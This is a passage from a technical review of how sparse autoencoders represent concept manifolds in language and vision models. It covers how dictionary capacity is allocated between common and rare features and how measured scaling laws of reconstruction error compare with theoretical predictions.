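The synthetic benchmark in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* has 48 manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. All have the same average size, and each has a random orientation in 128 dimensions. Each data vector is the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with n = 512 on two million vectors, with k from 3 to 25.

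The capture score measures how much of a single manifold's known contribution remains when only the few atoms whose directions best explain it are kept and all other coefficients are set to zero. The score was highest near k = 4. At lower k, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and at high k, many redundant atoms fired at each point, which is called dilution.

The embedding dimensions of the four active manifolds add up to 10.5 on average, so capturing all four fully takes about that many active atoms. The peak at k = 4 therefore can't mean that the autoencoder captured them all. The Ising couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly at k of about 8 to 16, which fits this count better.

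A further calculation, not in the paper, suggests that dilution was avoidable. The embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to 126, just under the 128 available. Randomly oriented subspaces are then almost certainly independent, so a linear encoder could read off every coordinate of every manifold. With an opposite pair of atoms for each coordinate, 252 atoms would reconstruct the data almost perfectly, and at most 16 would be active at once. The autoencoders with k = 16, 20 and 25 had more than enough atoms and active latents for this solution, yet training led to diluted codes. (By the paper's own definition, superposition starts when the total exceeds the ambient dimension, so the benchmark falls slightly short of it.)

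### Manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

The same paper took its real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they have 4,096 dimensions. Prompts that varied one concept at a time traced out nine manifolds, including a circle for the days of the week, a helix for years and a line for temperature. Moving an activation along several of these manifolds changed the model's output smoothly. After a prompt that stated a temperature, for example, the most likely description shifted gradually between words such as "freezing" and "hot".

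The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, most of them at k = 64, 128 or 256. For each manifold, they added atoms one by one, starting with the most useful. The variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's dimension, then leveled off. Pairs of opposite atoms could explain a doubling in the number of atoms, but the paper describes a much wider spread, with many partly redundant atoms, and concludes that current autoencoders dilute manifolds.

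Individual latents behaved like local detectors with overlapping ranges. On the manifold of years, some fired once every ten years, on a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. As latents were added, the reconstruction approximated each manifold piece by piece with nearly straight segments. Different autoencoders had quite different latents, but their codes on any one manifold had much the same geometry.

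None of the three laws describes such a code exactly. The straight segments suggest flat patches and an exponent near 4/d, but because some atoms are redundant, the number of distinct patches may grow more slowly than n. The fixed-group law fails because the autoencoders did not reserve a compact group of latents for any of these manifolds, even though they had enough active latents to span any one of them. The error therefore need not reach zero at a small n.

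Even so, manifolds like these are unlikely to explain a slow decline in total error. Many are one-dimensional (d = 1), in which case doubling the number of atoms divides the error by 4 under tiling and by 16 under flat patches. Once such a manifold has a few dozen well-placed atoms, little error remains on it. A small width exponent must come from higher-dimensional features, atoms placed elsewhere, noise, or imperfect training.

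In these experiments, total error hardly depended on n. At k = 128, the TopK autoencoder explained 86.1% of the variance with 32,768 latents and 84.8% with 65,536. For JumpReLU at the same k, doubling the width raised the explained variance from 84.6% to 85.2%. All the autoencoders trained on the same 500 million tokens, which may have been too few for the wider ones, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the best possible dictionaries.

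### Building the group into the autoencoder

If training doesn't find a compact group, the architecture can impose one. The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues divide the atoms into blocks and select whole blocks. Within an active block, each coefficient can take any value, including negative ones. On synthetic sums of manifolds, a single block recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder.

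On the image model DINOv3, blocks that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average, as measured by stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. Stable rank can be well below r. For the curve manifold in InceptionV1, it is about 3.4 if the first harmonic's 59% of the variance is split evenly between two axes, but capturing 89% of the variance takes six dimensions. An average of three therefore doesn't show that three active atoms per concept would be enough for a fixed group.

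Block-sparse dictionaries don't always capture a whole manifold in one block either. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained them on 128 synthetic features, half of them curved, using 256 three-dimensional blocks with four active per vector. These settings should have suited the data. On average, the best-matching block recovered 77% of a feature's variance, but some features split between two blocks that covered nearly perpendicular parts of the same manifold. Using 128 or 512 blocks did not prevent this. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, every feature ended up in exactly one block at least once, so the failures came from training, not a lack of capacity. A selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. *Guided Group Featurizers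 (GGF)* (2026) also argues that capacity is not the problem, and adds information about objects in the images to guide training.

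## How capacity is divided between common and rare features

The error laws for a single manifold treat its number of atoms as given. In a real dictionary, n atoms are divided among many features, some of which are active far more often than others. Quantization theory already has a solution to a version of this problem for codewords. The same calculation predicts that in sparse autoencoders, under some conditions, a few common manifolds get most of the atoms and rare features get none.

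### The optimal density of codewords

Let p(x) be the density of the data in d dimensions, and let g(x) be the density of the codewords, scaled so that it integrates to 1. With n codewords, a cell near x has a volume of about 1/(n g(x)), so the squared error there is proportional to $(n\,g(x))^{-2/d}$. Averaging over the data gives

$$D \approx Q_d\, n^{-2/d} \int p(x)\, g(x)^{-2/d}\, dx .$$

The best g minimizes this integral subject to $\int g = 1$. A Lagrange multiplier ν handles the constraint: at every point, the derivative of $p\,g^{-2/d} + \nu g$ with respect to g must be zero. Therefore

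$$\tfrac{2}{d}\; p\; g^{-(1+2/d)} = \nu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g \propto p^{\frac{d}{d+2}} .$$

The left side of the first equation is the reduction in error from adding a little codeword density at x. At the optimum this reduction is the same everywhere, since otherwise moving codewords would lower the total error. Substituting the solution into the integral gives the right-hand side of Zador's theorem.

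Gersho obtained the same density from Hölder's inequality. *The high resolution vector quantization problem with Orlicz norm distortion* (2010) treats the allocation as a convex optimization problem for a broader class of error measures. On curved manifolds, the optimal codewords also approach this density as n grows, if the data have a density on the manifold and their tails are not too heavy. Le Brigant and Puechmorel cite this theorem, by Iacobelli, in *Optimal Riemannian quantization with an application to air traffic analysis* (2018).

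Because d/(d+2) is less than 1, common regions get more codewords than rare ones, but a smaller share of the codewords than of the data. Where the data are 100 times as dense, the codewords are 4.6 times as dense in one dimension, 10 times in two and 46 times in ten. For a bell curve with variance 1, the best codeword density is a bell curve with variance 3. Only 4.6% of the data lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, but about 25% of the codewords do. Those codewords also account for about 25% of the error because, as Gersho showed, every cell of an optimal quantizer contributes equally to the error.

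### The allocation model for autoencoders

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, applied similar reasoning to neural networks that must learn many separate functions, each on its own cluster of data. Larger clusters contribute more to the loss, and the error on each cluster falls as a power of the capacity assigned to it. Michaud and colleagues adapted this model to sparse autoencoders, with latents as the units of capacity.

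They treat an activation vector as a sum of features, each confined to its own subspace and active with a small probability $p_i$. They then make three assumptions:

- Each latent is active only when one particular feature is.
- The latent's atom lies in that feature's subspace.
- The subspaces of different features are perpendicular.

The squared errors on different features then add up, as do the sparsity penalties. If $L(n_i)$ is the lowest loss on feature i that $n_i$ latents can achieve, the problem is to minimize

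$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i = n .$$

The third assumption can't hold exactly in a network with more features than dimensions. The first assumption fails under feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept the assumptions for convenience.

In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent represents it fully and a second adds nothing, so the best dictionary of $n$ latents has one for each of the $n$ most frequent features. If the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs with frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the total frequency of the missing features is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, and the avoidable part of the loss falls at the same rate. Michaud and colleagues note that this allocation fits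 Anthropic's earlier finding that its autoencoders learned features for concepts roughly in order of frequency.

A manifold can keep absorbing latents. If $L(n_i) = n_i^{-\beta}$ for every feature, the Lagrange condition is $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \nu$, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}} .$$

With the tiling exponent β = 2/d, the power becomes d/(d+2), the same as for codewords. Michaud and colleagues do not note this match, which follows from comparing the two formulas. The match requires manifolds of equal size. If their d-dimensional volumes $V_i$ differ, $n_i$ gains a factor of $V_i^{2/(d+2)}$, so large manifolds get more atoms than small ones of the same frequency. For flat patches, β is 4/d and the power is d/(d+4). Brill uses the same two exponents for networks that approximate functions by constant or linear pieces.

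### When rare features lose out

For power-law frequencies, the solution is $n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma = (1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$. Let F be the number of features found, meaning those with at least one latent. The rarest of them has about one, so $n_i = (F/i)^\gamma$, and adding up the latents gives

$$n = F^{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{F} i^{-\gamma} .$$

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows as $F^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$. The powers of F combine to give

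$$F \approx (1-\gamma)\,n = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{1+\beta}\; n ,$$

so the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant however large F becomes. In that case n grows as $F^\gamma$, and

$$F \propto n^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}} .$$

The number of features still grows, but the number per latent tends to zero. When α and β are equal, Brill finds that F is close to n/ln n for large n.

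The table lists values of n found by solving the equation numerically, assuming α = 0.7 and tiling on every manifold. The values are rough because the model only loosely specifies how much a feature's first latent contributes.

| Dimension d of each manifold | β = 2/d | Features found by 1 million latents | Features found by 100 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 430,000 | 43 million |
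| 2 | 1 | 180,000 | 16 million |
| 4 | 0.5 | 39,000 | 2.1 million |
| 8 | 0.25 | 11,000 | 310,000 |

The threshold, d = 2.9, lies between the second and third rows, but the results don't change abruptly there. Even at d = 2, where the number of manifolds found eventually grows in proportion to n, more than 80% of the latents go to manifolds that already have one. In the last row, the most frequent feature takes up about 30% of the dictionary.

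Reconstruction error does little to reveal this. The total loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$ if α is below β and as $n^{-\beta}$ if β is below α. At 1 million latents, features without a latent account for 38% of the loss in the first row but only 1.5% in the last row, although far more features are missing there. The dictionary leaves out these rare features because using the latents on common manifolds reduces the loss more.

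The constant in Zador's theorem contains the integral of $p^{d/(d+2)}$, which here becomes the sum of $p_i^{d/(d+2)}$ over all features. That sum is finite only if β is below α, which is the regime that Michaud and colleagues call pathological. For a quantizer, this regime is the ordinary one, and error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. In the benign regime, the rare features form too heavy a tail for Zador's law to hold, and error falls more slowly.

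### One manifold and many simple features

Real features may have different loss curves. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation with α = 0.5, in which the most frequent feature was a manifold with loss $n_1^{-\beta}$ and every other feature needed exactly one latent. When β was far below α, a simulated autoencoder with 100 million latents used 97 million of them on the manifold and found only 3 million features.

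The same condition of equal savings explains the number. One more latent on the manifold saves $\beta\, n_1^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for the next rare feature saves $F^{-(1+\alpha)}$, both relative to the frequency of the first feature. Setting these savings equal, with $n_1 + F$ = 100 million, gives the following results.

| β of the manifold | Features found by 100 million latents |
|---|---|
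| 0.05 | 2.9 million |
| 0.25 (tiling in 8 dimensions) | 11 million |
| 0.5 (tiling in 4 dimensions) | 61 million |
| 1 (tiling in 2 dimensions) | 99 million |

Three million is close to the worst case for this setup. If β is much smaller than 0.05, the number of features found rises again, because adding latents to the manifold then barely improves its reconstruction.

A β of 0.05 matches the slope that Michaud and colleagues measured on hollow spheres, but that slope is a poor guide here because the L1 penalty sets a fixed minimum on the loss. The allocation depends only on how much each extra latent reduces the loss, so the relevant exponent is the one for the loss above that minimum, and it is larger than the measured slope. The simulation shows that a single manifold can take up most of a dictionary, but the tiling exponents of ordinary manifolds give a less extreme result.

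### How steeply feature frequencies fall

Tiling crowds out rare features when the manifold's dimension d is above 2/α. Michaud and colleagues suggest that α might be between 0.5 and 0.7, which would put the threshold at about 3 to 4 dimensions. For flat patches, it would be about 6 to 8.

The suggested range comes from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents by how often they fire and plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. They took these slopes to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponds to one feature.

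This appears to be a slip. In their model, frequency is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the slope is −(1+α), and the measured slopes give α values of −0.26 and −0.43. A negative α can't hold for an infinite list of features, because the frequencies would add up to infinitely many active features per token, so the curve would have to become steeper at higher ranks. Taken literally over the measured range, though, the slopes put the autoencoders in the benign regime, whatever the dimension of the manifolds.

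They are weak evidence either way, because latent frequencies are a distorted record of feature frequencies. Michaud and colleagues name three causes: absorption, latents that stand for combinations of features, and tiling. The effect of tiling follows from the model. If a feature's $n_i$ latents each fire on an equal share of its points, each has a frequency of $p_i/n_i$. When β is below α, a large block of latents shares the most frequent feature and all have the same frequency, which makes the top of the curve flat. When α is below β, the slope becomes

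$$-\frac{(1+\alpha)\,\beta}{\beta-\alpha} ,$$

which is steeper than the slope for features. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, it is −2 instead of −1.5. Tiling can therefore bend the curve in either direction. The two Gemma Scope slopes also differ from each other over the same ranks, which would be odd if each latent simply recorded the frequency of one feature.

Other estimates differ even more. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), which uses autoencoder latents to search for images, fitted power laws to the number of images in which each latent fires. Across seven data sets, the exponents ranged from 1.20 to 2.32, so α would be 0.20 to 1.32. Michaud and colleagues also consider taking α from the scaling laws of language models, where loss falls as a power of parameter count, with an exponent of 0.07 or 0.34 depending on the study. They call this highly speculative because it assumes the features are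 the same units that the network learns one by one as it grows.

Brill derives a value of α from percolation theory, which studies the clusters that form when neighboring points link at random. At the point where a giant cluster is about to appear, and for data with at least six degrees of freedom, α is 1 and each cluster has dimension 4. A flat-patch learner would then have β = 1, exactly at the threshold, while a tiling learner would be past it. The next table lists the thresholds these values of α imply.

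| Source of α | α | Tiling crowds out rare features above d = | Flat patches do so above d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 2.9 to 4 | 5.7 to 8 |
| The same slopes, read as −(1+α) | −0.43 to −0.26 | never | never |
| Image latents in *Visual Words Meet BM25* | 0.20 to 1.32 | 1.5 to 10 | 3 to 20 |
| Scaling laws of language models | 0.07 to 0.34 | 6 to 29 | 12 to 57 |
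| Percolation theory | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With this much spread, the threshold of 3 to 4 dimensions is an illustration of the formula, not an estimate. Feature frequencies may not follow a power law at all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for autoencoders, uses one by default because concept frequencies in natural data tend to follow power laws, but it is an assumption that the features inside a network do too.

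### Whether neighboring atoms point the same way

If many latents tile one manifold, their atoms should be close together. Michaud and colleagues therefore measured the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbor in Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The similarities were well above those between random directions, but few were extremely high.

Some of the autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbor was above 0.97. In one autoencoder with 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbor of each of these was dead, meaning it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. These pairs were therefore not dividing a manifold between them, though the dead latents did waste capacity. Many of the surviving partners fired on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues have no explanation, but wonder whether the latents began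 to tile a manifold during training and one of each pair then died because this reduced the number active.

The result was different for the image model InceptionV1. In an autoencoder with 7,680 latents, trained on its activations with an L1 penalty, a meaningful fraction of atoms had a near-identical neighbor. These atoms could be tiling a manifold, or they could be duplicates. Two latents with the same atom can split its coefficient without changing the L1 penalty, which depends only on the sum. A penalty on the number of active latents, as in Gemma Scope, discourages such copies. The two results may therefore differ because of the training loss rather than because image models have more manifolds.

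The test can also miss something important here. Suppose atoms spread out as evenly as possible over a sphere centered on the offset. We can calculate from the best-known packings how many atoms are needed for nearest neighbors to reach a similarity of 0.97.

| Dimension of the sphere's surface | Atoms needed for a similarity of 0.97 |
|---|---|
| 1 (a circle) | 26 |
| 2 | about 240 |
| 4 | about 14,000 |
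| 8 | tens of millions |

On the eight-dimensional sphere, 10,000 atoms would have a nearest-neighbor similarity of only about 0.8. High similarity can therefore reveal tiling on circles and ordinary spheres, where the error falls so fast that tiling hardly threatens rare features. Tiling high-dimensional manifolds could take up most of a dictionary, but those atoms would remain far apart. The Gemma Scope result is evidence against massive tiling of low-dimensional manifolds and provides little evidence about tiling of high-dimensional ones.

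*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared five ways of telling which latents belong together, using autoencoders trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The test used the three most useful latents for each of three known manifolds (colors, days and temperature). Similarity between the latents' atoms failed to separate the manifolds, while two measures based on which latents fire together separated them most clearly. Nine latents are a small sample, but the result fits the geometry, because atoms that cover different parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions.

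### Reasons for doubt and later tests

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in the pathological regime, because they don't know how often the true features occur or what shapes the manifolds have. Their main reason for optimism is that, in their experiments, manifolds stopped absorbing latents once the radius varied. But they are unsure how autoencoders would handle a manifold with few intrinsic dimensions that curves through many ambient ones.

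*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* found diluted manifolds in Llama, which somewhat weakens the case for optimism. But the study did not measure how the number of atoms per manifold depends on the manifold's frequency, which is the model's central prediction.

Zaher and colleagues tested a different part of the model, the link between β and dimension. They trained TopK autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 latents on one synthetic manifold at a time. Among manifolds of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. This supports the idea that each feature's exponent depends mainly on its dimension. But because each data set contained only one manifold, manifolds did not compete for latents.

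*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites findings that many of the latents gained by enlarging a dictionary are narrower versions of existing features, not new concepts. The allocation model predicts this, but so do other accounts. A broad concept can split into separate subtypes without an underlying continuous manifold, and the sparsity penalty favors one specific latent over several general ones.

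Rare features can also be missing for lack of data. In the limited-data part of Brill's theory, a cluster can be learned only if it appears in the training set, and the number of clusters that appear grows as the number of examples to the power 1/(1+α). With α = 0.7, doubling that number takes 3.2 times as much data. A wide autoencoder trained on too few tokens could therefore miss rare features even if manifolds didn't use up the latents.

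The model's most basic assumption is that training finds the best allocation. Brill checked the formula on simulated clusters by trying 2,000 random allocations of 500 units of capacity, and the best ones were close to the predicted optimum. But the experiment set the allocations directly, so it didn't test whether training would find the best one.

There is evidence that sparse autoencoder training can settle away from the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, some of which occurred only together with others. In the two-feature case, the exact optimum is known to merge such features. None of the trained autoencoders merged them, and none recovered the full set of true features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity between a true feature and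 its closest atom was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many latents were active as there were features present. In such a dictionary, a latent doesn't correspond to any one feature, so the number of latents per feature isn't well defined.

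## Measured scaling laws set against the predictions

Theory predicts a width exponent of about 2k/(m − k) for unstructured data, 2/d or 4/d for manifolds, and α where missing rare features cause most of the error. The best-known fits to measured error also have an error floor, which none of these theories includes.

### A joint law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues fitted the first law for how error depends on n and k together. They trained TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, and ran each until its error had converged. With their constants, the share of variance left is

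$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} \;+\; e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085} .$$

The first term falls as a power of n, with a width exponent of 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. The second term is the floor, which depends on k but not on n. The table evaluates the formula.

| k | Width exponent s | Floor | Error at 131,072 latents | Error at 1,048,576 latents | Factor in n that halves the part above the floor |
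|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 19.9% | 41.9% | 35.6% | 71 |
| 50 | 0.181 | 19.2% | 39.0% | 32.7% | 46 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 17.7% | 33.6% | 27.7% | 23 |

At k = 50, the floor is the larger of the two terms once n passes about 160,000, so the meaning of the floor matters at least as much as the exponent.

The law holds only for k well below m. In GPT-2 small, where m is 768, error depended much less on n at k = 512, and many latents were active on a large share of tokens. The converged series excludes the autoencoder with 16 million latents because its training stopped early for lack of computing power.

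### What dimension the exponent implies

For white noise spread evenly over r dimensions, the lower bound on error falls with an exponent of about 2k/(r − k), as an earlier section derived. Setting this equal to the measured exponent s gives

$$r = k\left(1 + \frac{2}{s}\right) ,$$

which is about 430 at k = 32, 600 at k = 50 and 1,290 at k = 128. (Gao and colleagues do not make this calculation.)

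If the variance were spread evenly over a fixed number of dimensions, all three values would agree. With r fixed at 430, the exponent should rise from 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.85 at k = 128, but the fitted law reaches only 0.22. An uneven spread could explain the difference. A code with few atoms mostly captures the strongest directions, while one with more atoms also captures the many weaker ones. The remaining error is then spread over more dimensions, so enlarging the dictionary helps less than the even-spread formula predicts.

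This reading is rough because the formula gives the slope of a lower bound, and a real autoencoder's error can fall faster or slower than the bound. The three values of r all come from the same two fitted constants, so they are not separate measurements. They also depend on the floor. At k = 50, total error falls with an average exponent of only 0.10 between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, which would make r about 1,040 instead of 600.

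Most importantly, the other theories can produce the same exponent. The next table shows what an exponent of 0.181 would mean under each. The last row uses the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues.

| Main source of the falling error | Predicted exponent | What 0.181 implies |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured variation over r dimensions | 2k/(r − k) | r ≈ 600 |
| Manifolds that atoms tile | 2/d | d ≈ 11 |
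| Manifolds that flat patches cover | 4/d | d ≈ 22 |
| Rare features without an atom | α | α ≈ 0.18 |

One trend matches the first row, at least in direction. At k = 32, Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error and had smaller exponents. They also report an exponent of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, a much smaller model. Larger models have longer activation vectors, so their variance may be spread over more dimensions, but they probably also have more rare features, which could produce the same trend.

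### Sixty-eight layers of Gemma 2

A law fitted at one layer may not hold at others. Zaher and colleagues tested this in two stages, using 844 JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope that cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

In the first stage, they fitted each layer separately with

$$\ln L = a_0 + \beta_n \ln n + \beta_k \ln k + \gamma \ln n \ln k .$$

This is the law for GPT-4 without its floor, which they had to leave out because most layers have autoencoders of only two widths: 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the smaller model, and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger one. Two points determine a slope but can't show whether the curve is flattening. The exponent at k = 50 was high at the first layers, fell to a low in the middle of the network, and rose to another peak about five-sixths of the way through.

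In the second stage, they predicted each layer's exponent from the shape of its cloud of activation vectors. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbors. To measure curvature, they fitted one flat patch to each vector's 30 nearest neighbors and another to its 200 nearest, then checked how much more variance the wider patch left unexplained. They also measured how fast the patches rotate and how much the local dimension varies.

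Layers with higher dimension and curvature had smaller exponents. When Zaher and colleagues left out one layer at a time, curvature alone predicted the left-out layers' exponents with an R² of 0.98 in the smaller model and 0.87 in the larger. This is an easy test because neighboring layers are so alike. In a harder test, they held out blocks of adjacent layers, along with the layers just beside each block. The next table gives the R² on the held-out layers. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean.

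| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Best curve using only the layer's depth | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A relationship fitted on one of the two models also predicted the other's exponents, with an R² of at least 0.92. This is good evidence that geometry carries information about scaling that depth alone does not, but weaker evidence about causes. Geometry did not predict the variation left after fitting a flexible curve in depth, nor did depth predict the variation left after fitting geometry.

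Six layers, three in each model, were measured at enough dictionary widths to fit a scaling law with a floor. In the smaller model, the exponents fitted with a floor were between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers. Those fitted without one ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, and the lowest was at the layer with the highest curvature. Curvature therefore seems to predict the exponent fitted without a floor mainly because layers with high curvature have high floors, which flatten the curve. In each model, the fitted floors followed the order of both curvature and dimension. But with only three layers per model, the order would match in both models by chance one time in 36.

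Error falls considerably faster in Gemma than in GPT-4 when both are fitted the same way. With floors, the exponents are about 0.39 for Gemma and 0.181 for GPT-4. Without floors, the exponent is roughly 0.15 five-sixths of the way through Gemma, and about 0.10 for GPT-4 when its formula is treated the same way as Gemma's data over these widths. Zaher and colleagues compare Gemma's floorless exponent with GPT-4's 0.181, which comes from a fit with a floor. The two are within about 0.03, and they suggest that the missing floor explains part of the gap, but the apparent agreement comes from comparing two different quantities.

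The wider autoencoders may also be undertrained, which would lower the exponents and raise the floors. Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained on 4 billion tokens at widths up to 16,000, 8 billion from 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion at 1 million. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. By that rule, if 4 billion tokens are enough for 16,000 latents, 128,000 latents need about 15 billion and 1 million need about 60 billion. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the autoencoder with 128,000 latents had a higher error than the one with 16,000.

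For the floor fits, the researchers removed 19 of 212 error values because error rose with width or the local exponent looked implausible. Most came from the two largest widths. Removing them is reasonable if poor training caused these anomalies, but it also makes the remaining data fit the assumed law better.

### Dimension and curvature varied separately

In Gemma, dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so regression can't separate their effects well. The 150 synthetic manifolds mentioned earlier vary the two independently. Each starts as a flat patch with 4 to 16 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Adding 256 random cosine waves bends it, and the size of the waves sets the curvature. Zaher and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on each manifold, with the same stopping rule at every width.

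The next table shows how much of the variation between manifolds each property explained.

| Quantity | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error fell with n | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error left at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

These values cover the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. With six dimensions or fewer, 32 atoms can span both the flat patch and every direction in which it bends, so bending need not limit the reconstruction. Thirteen manifolds had no waves. Their error was below 0.00002, as expected, since 32 atoms can span a flat space of at most 16 dimensions.

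The flat-patch law, $\kappa^2 n^{-4/d}$ for curvature κ and dimension d, predicts this division because dimension sets the exponent and curvature sets only the constant factor. Curvature should therefore explain much of the error at any fixed width, even if the error falls to zero as width grows. The experiment supports the predicted rate, but it doesn't show that curvature creates an error floor.

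The formula 4/d doesn't transfer directly to Gemma. At the six layers where the fits included a floor, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 15 to 26, which gives predicted exponents of 0.15 to 0.27. The exponents fitted with a floor in the smaller model were well above this range. But the dimension estimates describe the whole cloud of activation vectors. Instead of covering that cloud as one surface, an autoencoder can add up separate approximations to several simpler manifolds, each with a lower dimension and a larger exponent.

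### Fits on other models

Two other studies extend the measurements beyond GPT-4 and Gemma. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) refitted the GPT-4 law, including the floor, to autoencoders for the image models ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The refitted law explained at least 99% of the variance in error at every layer tested, so its form also works outside language models. But a formula with six adjustable constants can fit almost any smooth, flattening surface, so the close fit is little evidence that the floor is real.

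Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, studied a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, on the language model Qwen3-8B-Base. It reads the inputs of each layer's MLP block and reconstructs the outputs. A latent at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. With an average of 10 active latents per layer, error fell as $n^{-0.16}$ as the number of latents per layer, $n$, grew from 8,192 to 32,768. At k = 10, the GPT-4 law gives a slower decline of $n^{-0.11}$, and its floor flattens the curve further.

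The two figures are not directly comparable. A late layer's reconstruction can draw on latents from dozens of earlier layers, so it effectively has more than 10 active atoms. The fit has no error floor, and a fourfold range of widths is too narrow to reveal one. In this study, as in the Gemma results, difficulty varies greatly with depth. When every layer had exactly 10 active latents, the unexplained variance was 5 to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer.

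### What a fitted floor can mean

With ideal atoms and ideal encoding, error approaches zero as the dictionary grows at any fixed k, even with only one active atom. Gao and colleagues at first expected no error floor for this reason, but they kept a term for one in their scaling law because it made their fits substantially better.

Zaher and colleagues argue in an appendix that curvature leaves an error that no number of atoms can remove, since k atoms span only a flat space and the manifold bends away from it. The argument holds for a patch of fixed size, but patches can shrink as n grows, and the error from bending shrinks with the fourth power of patch width. The paper's conclusion more cautiously describes an error that extra dictionary width reduces only slowly over the range that researchers can train, and it leaves open what happens in the limit of infinite width.

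A fitted floor must therefore come from a component whose error falls too slowly to notice, from a failure of the encoder or of training, or from both. The slow component alone can be very convincing. Take an invented error curve with two parts and no floor:

$$L = 0.3\left(\frac{n}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.044} + 0.2\left(\frac{n}{16{,}384}\right)^{-0.3} .$$

The first part falls as slowly as the white-noise bound for 2,304 dimensions and k = 50. The total error is 0.500 at 16,384 latents, 0.381 at 131,072 and 0.307 at 1,048,576. A power law plus a constant, with an exponent of 0.23 and a floor of 0.188, passes exactly through these points. At 8.4 million latents, the fit predicts an error of 0.262, and the true value is 0.259. The true error doesn't drop below the supposed floor until about 1.5 billion latents. No existing experiment could distinguish the two curves.

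### Unstructured noise

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured scale worst. As an extreme case, they trained autoencoders with k = 32 on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. Error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with 0.26 on GPT-2 small activations of the same dimension.

The theoretical bound for these sizes falls with an exponent of 2k/(m − k) = 0.087, more than twice the measured value. The encoder could account for most of the difference. A TopK encoder chooses every atom for its similarity to the input, and none to correct the errors of the others. Suppose the atoms are random and the k chosen ones have a cosine similarity of about t with the input. Their sum has a length of kt along the input and about $\sqrt{k(1-t^2)}$ across it. With the best overall scale, the share of variance left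 is

$$\frac{1-t^2}{1+(k-1)\,t^2} .$$

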